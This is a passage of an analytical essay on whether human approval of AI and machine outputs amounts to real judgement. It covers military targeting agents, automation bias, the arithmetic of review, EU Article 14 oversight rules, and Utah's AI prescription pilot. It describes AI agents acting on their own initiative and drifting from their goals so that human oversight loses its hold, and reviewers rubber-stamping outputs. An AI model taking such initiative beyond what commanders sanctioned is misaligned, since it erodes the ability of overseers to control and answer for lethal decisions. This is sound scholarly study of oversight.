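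In his June memorandum, Trump sided with the Pentagon on the general point, telling agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on.

The government can ask Anthropic Estlund's question about what makes a company the boss of the country's weapons. An army does need to know that its equipment will work in a war. But Anthropic refused to supply its product for two purposes, which is different from claiming authority over the army, and the government remained free to look for another supplier.

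A safeguard against fully autonomous weapons also covers only part of the problem, because it would not stop a model from sorting intelligence and proposing targets that an officer then approves.

### Judgement displaced before anyone approves

Davidovic thinks that this kind of use can remove human judgement from a strike even though a person approves it. Her argument concerns agents built on language models that combine battlefield data. It runs roughly as follows:

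1. For a requirement of human judgement to achieve anything, someone's judgement must help to explain and justify why the army struck this target and not another.
2. What mostly explains this is the purpose of the mission and the data that identify and assess possible targets.
3. When an agent combines the data and manages the battle, it interprets both.
4. So human judgement no longer explains enough of the result, whoever gives the final approval.

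The third step depends on four features of these agents. They take the initiative, for example by sending another drone to look again without asking anyone. They interpret instructions and messy reports. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder them as things change. They also remember earlier events. If tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a vehicle, an agent might accept a less certain identification the next time. An officer could not easily tell whether the agent had made a mistake or was using information the officer lacked.

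Programmers could write a rule requiring the agent to consult a person when its confidence falls below a certain level. Davidovic replies that a language model would still interpret the rule. This is true of a rule given to the model in words, but ordinary software outside the model can block an action until someone approves it, and Davidovic recommends such safeguards herself.

She answers three objections. One is that people exercise judgement when they develop and test the agent. She accepts that nobody has to make every decision along the way, but thinks that an agent which keeps revising its goals produces results too far from what its developers or the commander intended.

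People could also oversee the agent as it works. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions in real time without using another AI agent. The overseers would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, not whether the man by the truck is a lawful target.

The remaining objection is that a person still chooses the final target. She compares that person to a prosecutor who receives a selective file from a police officer. The file includes evidence that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but it omits a video that confirms his alibi. The officer's choice of what to include explains why an innocent man is charged, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

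The comparison is good, but the police officer in it is a person. Commanders have always relied on analysts who decide what to pass on, so a strike never depended on the commander's judgement alone. But with an agent, there may be no analyst who weighed the evidence. How much that matters depends on why people want human judgement.

Davidovic lists four purposes for human judgement: safety, responsibility, dignity and institutional stability. The last seems to include the idea that only people can properly apply rules written for people to follow, such as the laws of war. Each purpose would require judgement at a different point. If the aim is safety, an agent that made fewer mistakes than analysts would be an improvement, and human judgement might be most useful in testing it. Responsibility requires someone who understands the agent well enough to answer for using it. If dignity requires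 a person to consider each target, as some of its defenders hold, testing the agent or having a commander accept the blame will not meet that requirement, but a human analyst who reads the reports will come closer. Armies could preserve institutional stability by keeping people in the roles that the law assumes they fill, but only if those people still do the work.

Davidovic concludes that if human judgement is necessary, militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data and manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. She does not expect a ban, because militaries already want the technology. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

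She advises against relying on human judgement as a main safeguard where it cannot do its job. She calls it "window dressing" in those cases, and fears that it draws attention away from testing and technical limits. She also wants policymakers to limit how far human judgement may be from the result. The Senate committee's requirement to record the data and logic behind each choice of target would help with either aim, if the records include what the agent left out.

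## Whether human approval of a machine's decision is judgement

In many systems a person has to approve a machine's recommendation before anyone acts on it, but approval doesn't show that the person judged the case. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest asking whether the reviewer has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the recommendation.

A judge who has to confirm a program's recommendation of 36 months for the bookkeeper needs the file and time to read it, because the program's summary may leave out the parent's illness. The judge must also be competent to sentence someone without the program, and must be free to impose 24 months instead without being penalised for it. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a four-page justification and a call from the chief judge, most busy judges will agree. A judge who has all of this, considers the case and still settles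 on 36 months has exercised judgement, even though the program proposed the same sentence. A judge who lacks the time or the file has delegated the decision to the program, despite signing it.

### Automation bias

Reviewers who are free to disagree with a machine often don't, partly because of automation bias, which has several causes. The machine is usually right, so checking is tedious and rarely finds an error. Reviewers see the machine's answer first and then look for evidence that supports it. It is also easier to defend a mistake made by following the machine than one made by overruling it.

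During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's system classified an approaching aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both men in a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, so they had little outside information with which to check the system's classification.

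On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. The Tornado shootdown is therefore the better example of automation bias, because the Patriot crew approved that shot.

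Deferring to a machine is sensible if it is right more often than you are and you have no relevant information that it lacks. It becomes a bias when you have reason to doubt the machine and follow it anyway. The Patriot crews had a general reason for doubt, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign and the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a small rate of misclassification would produce false alarms.

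People can often tell good advice from bad, but not reliably. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

### When review improves accuracy

Suppose that a decision has two options, one of them correct. Let a be the probability that the machine is right, c the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of its right outputs that the reviewer overturns. Accuracy after review is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c. This is higher than a only if

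(1 − a)c > af, or equivalently c/f > a/(1 − a).

If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, a/(1 − a) is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn an error as to overturn a correct output. In 1,000 cases the machine gets 950 right and 50 wrong, and four invented reviewers would have these effects:

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
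|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| c = 60%, f = 2% | 30 | 19 | 96.1% |
| c = 60%, f = 4% | 30 | 38 | 94.2% |
| c = 80%, f = 10% | 40 | 95 | 89.5% |

The reviewer in the last row catches four out of five errors but does the most damage. Anyone who measured only errors caught would rate that reviewer the best.

Real reviewers may fall well short of a ratio of 19. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, into which the researchers had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs, a ratio of 4.4. Overturning everything they disagreed with would have improved a system only if it was right less than about 81 per cent of the time. The experts also often recognised a bad output without changing their own ratings.

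AI reviewers can also catch many errors without improving the result much. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that checked their own work caught the largest share of errors but did not significantly improve accuracy. They rejected answers often, including 35 per cent of the correct ones. This did little damage, since 15 of the 18 correct answers they rejected stayed the same after revision. But only 15 per cent of their rejections led to a useful correction, compared with 43 per cent for a reviewer from a different model family. That reviewer caught fewer errors but was the only one to improve accuracy significantly.

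Review gets harder as machines improve. At 99 per cent accuracy the required ratio is 99, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare events. It adds that better machines can increase total harm if people use them more. If AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

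Counting errors gives them all equal weight. If leaving a wrong output in place does harm W and overturning a right one does harm R, review reduces harm when (1 − a)cW > afR. If a system proposes 1,000 strikes, 950 on fighters and 50 on civilians, a reviewer with the rates from the teaching videos would prevent 22 wrongful strikes and let 95 fighters go. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as letting a fighter go, the review prevents 220 units of harm and causes 95, so it is worth having even though it lowers accuracy.

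But if a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as letting a fighter escape, an officer who vetoed strikes by tossing a coin would also reduce the harm. This would prevent 25 wrongful strikes, equivalent to 500 escapes, and let 475 fighters escape. Cancelling every strike would reduce the harm further. The benefit in that case comes from attacking less often, and the army could get it by setting a stricter threshold for strikes, without anyone judging individual targets.

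Review can also be harder to justify when one kind of error does more harm than the other. For a program that flags bleeding on the brain, dismissing a true alarm might be ten times as bad as acting on a false one. If 95 per cent of the program's alarms were true, a reviewer would have to be more than 190 times as likely to dismiss a false alarm as a true one for review to do more good than harm.

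This arithmetic does not apply to the choice between a sentence of 24 months and one of 36, because there is no correct sentence against which to measure c or f.

### Experiments with people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. If accuracy was the only aim, it would usually have been better to use only the stronger of the two.

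Whether combining people and AI helped depended mainly on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, adding AI improved on their results by 0.46, but when AI was better, adding people worsened its results by 0.54. One team had tested several tasks with the same AI accuracy and the same pool of participants. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

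Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy on tasks where people chose between fixed options. They seemed to do better on tasks such as writing, though that gain could have been due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanation, made no significant difference. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as most oversight rules require. But the experiments mostly used tasks that researchers had devised, so the results may not apply to courts or hospitals.

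The AI in those experiments is now old, but newer systems show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task. The human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they treat the finding about dividing the work as a hypothesis to test. If AI overtakes people at more tasks, there will be more decisions of the kind where human review has tended to lower accuracy.

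*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of the condition above and applies it to seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the doctors and AI together did better than both the doctors alone and the AI alone.

In one of the unsuccessful studies, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The published counts imply that the radiologists overturned 66 per cent of its errors but 20 per cent of its correct answers, and accuracy fell to 77 per cent. In a successful study, 21 endoscopists examined video clips with a real AI tool that was right 73 per cent of the time. They overturned 42 per cent of its errors and only 5.5 per cent of its correct answers, and accuracy rose to 80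 per cent.

In the knee study, radiologists lost more accuracy through stubbornness than through automation bias. In 238 cases, a radiologist began with a wrong diagnosis, saw the right one from the AI and kept the wrong one. A radiologist abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 21 cases. These results don't fit the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues warn of, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A warning against trusting the AI might have made these radiologists less accurate.

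A second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that whether combining human and model judgements helps depends in large part on how much their errors overlap. It also finds that current models do not naturally make the pattern of forecasting errors needed for the combination to help. This is one reason the judge needs the original file. A judge who reads only the program's summary is likely to repeat the program's errors.

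AI can also help people check decisions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed cases in which a court may rule against someone who never responded to a claim. Those who used an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26 per cent faster than those who didn't.

### Losing the ability to check

A competent reviewer may become less competent by relying on the machine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy, which highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres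 introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

A drop of six percentage points would matter a lot to patients, but the study does not prove that the tool caused it. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and other things at the centres may have changed. The study also covered only a few months and one skill, which depends heavily on attention. It can't show whether the doctors' performance would have recovered, or whether the same thing happens to judges.

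Shannon Vallor raised a similar worry about ethics in "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015). Vallor argues that people acquire moral skills through practice, as Aristotle thought they acquired practical wisdom, so they may lose these skills or never develop them if machines take over the practice. Vallor also thinks technology could strengthen moral skills, depending on how people use it. The worry about deskilling is plausible for new judges in particular, because someone who has only ever confirmed sentences proposed by a program would be reviewing work they had never learned to do. But nobody has measured moral deskilling as Budzyń's team measured adenoma detection, and doing so would be hard without agreement on which moral decisions are correct.

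### Oversight rules and who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't do much about a machine's errors may still be blamed for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were sending water to the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room did not show the operators the water level directly, and the indicator they had to rely on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

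Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been streaming a television programme, so a person in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault. Elish objects that operators get more blame than their share of control justifies.

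Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for bad algorithms. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review. Agencies could collect some of that evidence by planting known errors, as the researchers did with the teaching videos, and measuring how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

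Lawmakers still rely heavily on human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, including some that courts, employers and police forces use, but not for military systems.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to build these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and does not protect reviewers who refuse more often than their employer would like. Being aware of a bias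 is also a weak defence against it when a reviewer has 200 files to clear by the end of the day.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. If two reviewers worked independently at the rates from the teaching videos, and either could block a match, they would block about 69 per cent of false matches and 19 per cent of true ones. The ratio of false to true matches blocked is worse than with one reviewer, but requiring a second makes sense if arresting the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one.

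Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the rules for the first group were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them.

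### Reasons for review besides accuracy

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) defend human oversight partly on other grounds: it gives the people affected someone to hold accountable and makes room for empathy. They describe a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student is looking after siblings at home. The teacher can then offer an extended deadline or a different kind of assessment, based on information that a program marking only the student's work would not have.

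The teacher also learned something that wasn't in the data, which is a reason to let people contest decisions even if accuracy is the aim. Contested cases are more likely than others to contain errors. The machine in the earlier example gets 950 cases right and 50 wrong. If 25 people with wrong decisions and 50 with right ones complain, the machine is right in only two thirds of the contested cases, so a reviewer needs a ratio above 2 instead of 19. The experts on teaching videos, with their ratio of 4.4, would correct 11 errors and spoil five correct decisions. If they reviewed all 1,000 cases, they would correct 22 and spoil 95. However, a system that relies on complaints doesn't help people who don't know they can complain, or who are too ill or frightened to do so.

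Review can also make a decision more legitimate. People in the experiments on robot courts thought a procedure was fairer if it included a hearing, and a defendant may reasonably want someone with authority to listen even if the sentence stays the same. Reviewers can also help an institution learn by recording why a decision was wrong, so that engineers can fix the problem and legislators can debate it. These benefits may justify some loss of accuracy. A reviewer who approves each decision in 20 seconds, as officers described doing with the names Lavender produced, provides none of them.

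### Saving judgement for the decisions that need it

If good review takes time and attention, an institution has to choose where to use them. Wood and Rebera propose treating judgement as a limited resource, which tiredness, stress and overload deplete and which rest restores. Novices use more of it than veterans do on the same decision.

Their example is a commander whose enemy is massing forces but has not attacked. She can handle the present situation, but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front or begins sabotage behind her lines. She might then let software sort surveillance reports, or let it fire interceptors under preset conditions. She might also hand over the whole process of choosing and attacking targets, but only for incoming missiles and drones. That would leave her more time for decisions about people.

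Wood and Rebera want commanders to avoid opaque systems by default and to delegate only when they would otherwise run out of judgement. They imagine a commander's judgement as a meter that runs from 100 to 0. A commander who has delegated something should end the day close to 0, because any judgement left over means she delegated too much. They think this would also limit deskilling, since people would still make most decisions themselves. They admit they have no sure remedy if commanders always delegate the same task first.

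The meter is a poor guide in practice because nobody can read it, and exhausted people are bad at noticing how exhausted they are. A commander who finished each day near 0 would also have little left for an attack at midnight. The rule also fits badly with Wood and Rebera's allowance for systems that clearly improve results. If software identifies incoming missiles better than she can, she should use it whether she is fresh or tired.

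Their idea is more useful for choosing which decisions to keep. A judge with one free hour could glance at 60 sentences proposed by a program, or spend the hour on the case of the bookkeeper, who has objected to the proposed sentence and whose parent's illness the program did not take into account. Glancing at all 60 would let the judge sign every file, but the bookkeeper's sentence is the only one that an hour's reading would be likely to change.

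## Judgement and the automation of professional work

A judge with one free hour can exercise only so much judgement, and people usually pay well for things in short supply. Some economists expect this scarcity to protect professionals. They argue that as machines lower the price of prediction, the human judgement used with it becomes more valuable.

### Prediction, payoffs and a biopsy

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction and judgement narrowly. Prediction is using information you have to produce information you lack, such as the chance that a lump is cancer. Judgement is working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. Textbook decision theory assumes people already know these payoffs, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that finding them takes time and effort.

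Suppose a clinic sees ten kinds of patient in equal numbers and cannot tell them apart. The standard treatment is worth 60 to everyone. A newer one is worth 100 to half of the kinds and nothing to the other half, so giving it to everyone would be worth 50 on average. The doctor therefore gives everyone the standard treatment and gains nothing by working out which kinds the newer one would suit. Suppose a test can then identify two of the ten kinds. Working out the right treatment for those patients adds 20 each on average, or 4 per patient across the clinic. If the test can identify five kinds, the gain rises to 10 per patient, so better prediction has made the doctor's judgement two and a half times as valuable.

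In the model, this relationship reverses when judgement is so quick that people would think through every possibility anyway. Prediction then mainly saves them from thinking about situations that never arise.

A decision about a biopsy shows how the two fit together. Let p be the probability that the lump is cancer, C_FP the cost of a needless biopsy (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed cancer (a false negative). A biopsy has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the lump alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The biopsy is the better choice when

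p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is justified when the risk of cancer is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. If a missed cancer is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Two doctors who agree that a patient's risk is 4 per cent can therefore disagree about the biopsy. A more reliable estimate of 4 per cent would not settle the disagreement, because the doctors differ on how much worse one error is than the other, which is a matter of judgement.

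But better prediction can also reduce the need to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Suppose 100 patients each have a 4 per cent risk of cancer, and a perfect scan then shows which four have it. Both doctors will choose the same four patients, whatever ratio they had in mind. Agrawal and colleagues' example of credit card fraud works the same way. A bank that is certain a payment is fraudulent refuses it, and has to compare the harms of the two possible mistakes only when it is unsure. Better prediction therefore makes judgement less valuable where the only difficulty was not knowing the facts, but more valuable where people can know the facts and still not know what to do, as the doctor might if a scan showed exactly how disabled the man on the ventilator would be.

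### Learning the costs from past choices

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can do this kind of judging. They wrote that, outside simple closed settings, an AI had no way to work out what people value. But anyone can use the threshold formula in reverse to infer people's values from their decisions. If records show that a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the risk is above 3 per cent, the doctor is treating a missed cancer as 0.97/0.03, or about 32, times as bad as a needless biopsy. Developers train language models in a similar way. People choose between pairs of answers, and an algorithm finds a scoring rule that reproduces their choices.

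The method can go wrong because choices depend on beliefs as well as values. The same records could come from a doctor who thinks a missed cancer is 32 times as bad, or from one who thinks it is nine times as bad but mistakes a risk of 3 per cent for one of 10 per cent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives a related limit for AI agents. Different internal models can fit the same behaviour, so past behaviour may only put bounds on what an agent will do elsewhere. A hospital could separate a doctor's beliefs from their values by also recording the doctor's estimate of each patient's risk.

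Doctors may also order biopsies because they fear lawsuits or earn a fee for each one, and a program trained on their decisions would then learn to weigh the doctor's interests as well as the patient's. If one doctor uses a threshold of 2 per cent for ordering a biopsy and another uses 10, a program trained on both may settle on 5, which neither accepts. These are good reasons to check what a program has learned and to ask patients what they want. They don't show that only people can learn to weigh a patient's interests, because a trainee who copies a doctor afraid of lawsuits picks up the same habit.

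Agrawal and colleagues concede that people can encode judgement in a machine, and that the more often people exercise it alongside a prediction program, the more chances others have to study and program it. They also speculate that machines may suit very rare situations, because nobody knows what is best in them and a default will do. That might work for a bank's fraud department, but a default sentence for unusual defendants is what Aristotle wanted judges to avoid. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), whose subtitle describes a move from scarce to abundant evaluation, raises a broader doubt about the economic claim. If evaluation does become abundant, there is little reason to expect a lasting premium for evaluating options.

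A machine that learned all the payoffs would still lack judgement in the philosophers' sense. For the economists, judgement ends once someone knows the payoffs, and the rest is arithmetic. Arendt would have called most of that calculation. Chang denies that a hard choice has payoffs to be discovered, and nobody in the economic model has to answer to the patient. A hospital could therefore automate judgement in the economists' sense and still owe the patient a doctor who takes responsibility. For the same reason, a rise in the pay of people with good judgement would not be evidence about whether it is wrong to delegate their decisions.

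### Polanyi's paradox and the Susskinds

Economists once had a simpler reason to expect professional work to survive. In 2014 David Autor named it Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Programmers had to spell out every step, so computers took over tasks whose steps people could describe, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Computers did badly at tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense, which are common at both ends of the pay scale. A lawyer has to read a jury, for example, and a hotel cleaner has to work around the guests' belongings. This helped explain why American employment had grown in well-paid and badly paid jobs while shrinking in between.

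Autor saw two ways round the paradox. An employer can simplify the workplace, as warehouses do when robots carry shelves to the workers, or a machine can learn from examples what nobody can describe. In 2014 he was cautious about the second approach, which has gone much further than he expected. He has since argued that AI could help more people do expert work, with nurses taking on decisions that doctors now make. Doctors might then be paid less for their judgement, because more people could supply it.

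Richard and Daniel Susskind went further in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People go to professionals to solve problems, and do not usually want professional judgement for its own sake.
2. Judgement helps because it deals with uncertainty.
3. Machines can deal with uncertainty in other ways, for instance by finding patterns in more past cases than any lawyer could read.
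4. So machines can solve many of these problems without exercising judgement.

The Susskinds use the term "AI fallacy" for the belief that a machine must think like an expert to perform like one. One of their examples is eBay, whose online system handled about 60 million disputes between buyers and sellers a year, far more than American courts could have heard.

The argument works well for a dispute over a lamp that arrived cracked, where both sides want only a quick and fair answer. It works less well where people want more than an answer from the professional. The wife of the man on the ventilator may want the doctor to share responsibility for the decision, and a program that only gave her the right answer would leave her to bear that responsibility alone.

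Defenders of the professions add that clients mostly can't check the work they pay for. Clients have to trust the professional, who in return has a duty to put their interests first and can lose a licence for failing to. The Susskinds describe this as a bargain between the professions and society, and complain that the professions have kept it badly, because most people can't afford them. That complaint is strong for people who would have no lawyer at all if they couldn't use a legal program. But the duty matters most when the provider gains from giving bad advice. A doctor who is paid by the visit has a motive to see patients needlessly, and a company that is paid for each prescription has a motive to prescribe needlessly. The doctor risks losing a licence, but the company runs no similar risk unless the law gives it an equivalent duty.

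### The bottlenecks of 2013

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. An algorithm then extended the labels to 702 occupations, based on how much each one required skills that machines lacked. Frey and Osborne estimated whether machines could do these jobs and did not forecast how many people would lose them.

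They grouped the missing skills into three bottlenecks. One was perception and manipulation, such as working with the fingers or in a cramped space. This bottleneck has eased but remains. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

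Creative intelligence was another bottleneck, but it no longer is one in mathematics. In October 2026 an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a puzzle. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. Frey and Osborne thought the main difficulty in automating creativity was that people can't agree on what counts as creative. Mathematics avoids this because mathematicians can check a proof, so the result is weaker evidence about novels or architecture.

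The remaining bottleneck was social intelligence, including negotiation, persuasion and care. Machines now do much of this well in writing, and assessors have rated a model's consultations as more empathetic than doctors'. Doing well in writing doesn't show that a machine can sit with a frightened patient or calm a courtroom.

Parts of Frey and Osborne's ranking now look reversed. They gave roofers a 90 per cent chance of being automatable, mathematicians about 5 per cent, and judges 40 per cent. They considered only whether machines could do the work, without accounting for licensing rules or constitutional rights.

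### A program that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah allowed a chatbot to renew prescriptions, a task the law had reserved for licensed people. The firm Doctronic runs the chatbot under a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive rules for companies with new technology. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer some questions and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Under the pilot's design, Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The chatbot then works on its own and calls in a clinician only when its rules require it. It may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle addictive drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

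Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state that the board had learned of the scheme only after it started. They asked the state to suspend it immediately, arguing that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". The board's chair, the family doctor Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). These drugs are on the list, and they become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit.

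The board was describing how doctors ought to renew prescriptions, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the program with how doctors actually renew them. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the program should need access to patients' health records, and compares the advantages of access with the information routinely used for renewals across American healthcare. A doctor who approves a pharmacy's request between appointments may not have reassessed anything, but can usually open the patient's file. Nonalgorithmic cites a JAMA Internal Medicine article noting that public documents do not show that Doctronic's program can see laboratory results, although some medicines on its list are safe only with regular blood tests.

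In the first five months the program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two approved. Needing only one approval out of two makes a high figure easy to reach, since two doctors tossing coins would have reached 75 per cent. Slides from the State of Utah make a fairer comparison, reporting that clinicians agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other.

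However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information that the program had gathered. If it failed to ask about an ulcer, they would not have known about the ulcer either. Their agreement is evidence that the program draws sensible conclusions from the information it gathers, but Smith worries about facts that never come up, and only patients' later health can show how often that happens.

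Doctors also thought that 31 per cent of the program's refusals were too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning it means moving a threshold like the one for the biopsy. Someone has to decide how many harmful renewals to accept to spare other patients a delay, which is judgement in the economists' sense. A company that charges for renewals has a financial interest in that decision, so the state has a good reason to set the threshold itself.

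Nonalgorithmic gives more recent figures, for January to September. The program completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the program about safety. Doctronic reports no harm to patients, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the data for the state.

If a renewal harms someone, it is unclear who is accountable. A doctor who made the same mistake would be identifiable, licensed and insured. The JAMA Internal Medicine article, as Nonalgorithmic reports, found that responsibility for the program is spread over the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. Doctronic's terms cap damages and deny that any doctor–patient relationship exists. The company has malpractice insurance, but the health law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting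 with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether it bears a doctor's responsibility, mostly because no one has brought the question to them. Insurance may pay an injured patient, but it does not give the patient anyone who can explain the decision.

Utah has since gone further, though with more supervision. In October it authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The state is also trying AI in physical therapy after childbirth and bringing in outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

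### Denials, awards and proofs

Under a California law in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A program may still approve a request by itself. The law therefore requires a clinician to make the decisions in which a mistake would harm the patient, and leaves the insurer to pay for mistaken approvals.

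The clinician must consider the patient's history and circumstances, but the law sets no minimum time for doing so. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but if it is right, almost none of those denials involved a doctor's judgement.

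The parties to a private dispute can agree to use an AI arbitrator. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which provides arbitrators to people who want to stay out of court, introduced one for construction disputes that both sides argue in writing. The program summarises each side's case, has the parties check the summary, and drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it, and signs it. Consent answers much of Estlund's question about authority here, because two building firms may choose whom they like to settle a dispute over a bill, but a criminal defendant has made no such choice.

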